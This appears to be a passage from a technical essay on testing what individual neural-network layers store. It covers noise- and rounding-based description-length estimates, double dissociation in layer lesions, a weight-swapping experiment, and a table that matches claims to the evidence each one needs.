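Achille and colleagues define the measure for a whole network, but a tester can estimate something similar for one layer. The tester adds random noise to the layer's $n$ weights and increases its variance $\sigma^2$ until the average loss reaches the tolerance. If the mean squared weight is $s^2$, and $P$ is a normal distribution around zero with variance $s^2 + \sigma^2$, the description length is

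$$\frac{n}{2} \log_2\left(1 + \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\right) \text{ bits.}$$

A rounding test gives a similar estimate. If a layer stays within the tolerance when its weights are rounded to $b$ bits each, then $nb$ bits plus the scale factors are enough to store it. Both estimates are upper limits, because a better code might need fewer bits. For instance, giving every weight the same noise wastes bits on weights that could tolerate more.

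This measure separates a layer's sensitivity from how much information it stores. Suppose layer A has a million weights and tolerates noise with a variance of $s^2/3$, while layer B has ten million weights and tolerates a variance of $3s^2$. Layer A is much more sensitive, but the formula gives it 1 million bits and layer B about 2.1 million. The measure also handles the layer that multiplies everything by 100, which does enormous damage when removed but takes at most 16 bits to describe.

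The estimate still does not show where a network stores a particular fact, partly because it depends on the code. A code centred on zero counts the random signs that weights keep from initialisation as information, whereas a layer that still works when reset to its starting weights needs almost no bits if the code is centred on those weights. Achille and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of code is arbitrary, and they are more interested in how the length changes with $\beta$ than in any single value. A tester should therefore state the code and measure the layer at several tolerances.

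The estimate also holds the other layers fixed, so it misses a table that two layers both contain. And a bit count does not show what the bits are used for. A layer that only passes information on may need precise weights, and the formula counts those bits the same way as bits that record capitals.

Adding noise to a network's weights can limit how much information the network stores, as well as measure it. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) proposes adding this noise during training, in amounts ranging from none to enough that the weights hold no information about the training data.

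### Double dissociation and the microprocessor

A standard way to strengthen evidence from brain lesions is to look for a double dissociation. For example, damage to one region harms reading but not speech, while damage to another harms speech but not reading. The first result alone could mean that reading is the more fragile ability, but the second rules out that explanation.

The same reasoning applies to layers. Suppose two tasks both depend on a single quantity $r$, such as the overall quality of the activations, and both scores rise with $r$. If removing layer A leaves a lower $r$ than removing layer B, then removing A must harm both tasks at least as much as removing B does. A crossed result, in which removing A harms the first task more and removing B harms the second more, rules out this single-quantity explanation, which a test with one task cannot do.

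Jonas and Kording's simulated microprocessor shows the limits of this method. Disabling a single transistor sometimes stopped only one game, and different transistors stopped different games, so comparing two of them can give a double dissociation. Yet the processor stores none of the games, because it reads their instructions from memory outside the chip. Jonas and Kording say that such results are unlikely to hold for other games.

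They also say that the lesions would have shown more about what each part did if the processor had repeated the same arithmetic operation at every step. Disabling a larger unit, such as the entire graphics chip, might reveal a rough division of labour. But they consider locating a function only an early step towards understanding how the system works.

A layer test is easier to interpret if its tasks differ in only one respect, such as naming the capitals and naming the longest rivers of the same countries, with the same prompt format and scoring. If removing layer 10 harmed only the answers about capitals and removing layer 14 harmed only those about rivers, general fragility and trouble with the answer format would be unlikely explanations. This double dissociation would be evidence that the network depends on each layer for one task and not the other. It would not show that either layer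 stores the information, because each might only pass on information from an earlier layer.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

A more direct test of storage checks whether different facts would have led to different weights in a layer. The tester takes two copies of a trained model and trains them further on texts that are identical except for some invented facts. For example, the capital of an imaginary country is Arvo in one copy's texts and Belin in the other's. The tester then swaps one layer between the two models. If their answers swap too, the weights of that layer distinguish the two facts. Layers that only rescale or pass on information would usually be much the same in both models, so swapping them should not swap the answers.

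A fact that depends on several layers may transfer only if all of them are swapped together. If swapping either of two layers changes the answer, the fact may lie in their combination. The result also applies only to facts added by this extra training, which may not be stored where the original training would have put them.

The table lists claims roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
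|---|---|
| This change to the layer lowered this score. | Scores before and after on the same examples, with an interval |
| An observer can read the property from the layer's activations. | A probe that works on new examples, compared with guessing |
| The network is especially sensitive to errors in this layer. | Noise of equal relative size in every layer, repeated with new draws |
| The network needs the layer's output for this task. | Large damage with the mean or an optimal constant in place of the output |
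| The network needs the layer for this task and not for a similar one. | A double dissociation with matched tasks and the same scoring, repeated on new examples |
| The task depends on what training changed in the layer. | Large damage when the layer goes back to its own starting weights |
| A given number of bits is enough for this layer's part in the task. | A rounded or noisy version that keeps the loss within a stated tolerance, with the code described |
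| The layer's weights hold these particular facts. | Answers that follow the layer when the tester swaps it between models trained on different facts |
| The facts are in this layer and nowhere else. | All of the evidence for the previous claim, no such effect from swapping any other layers, and failed attempts to recover the facts after erasing them from this layer |
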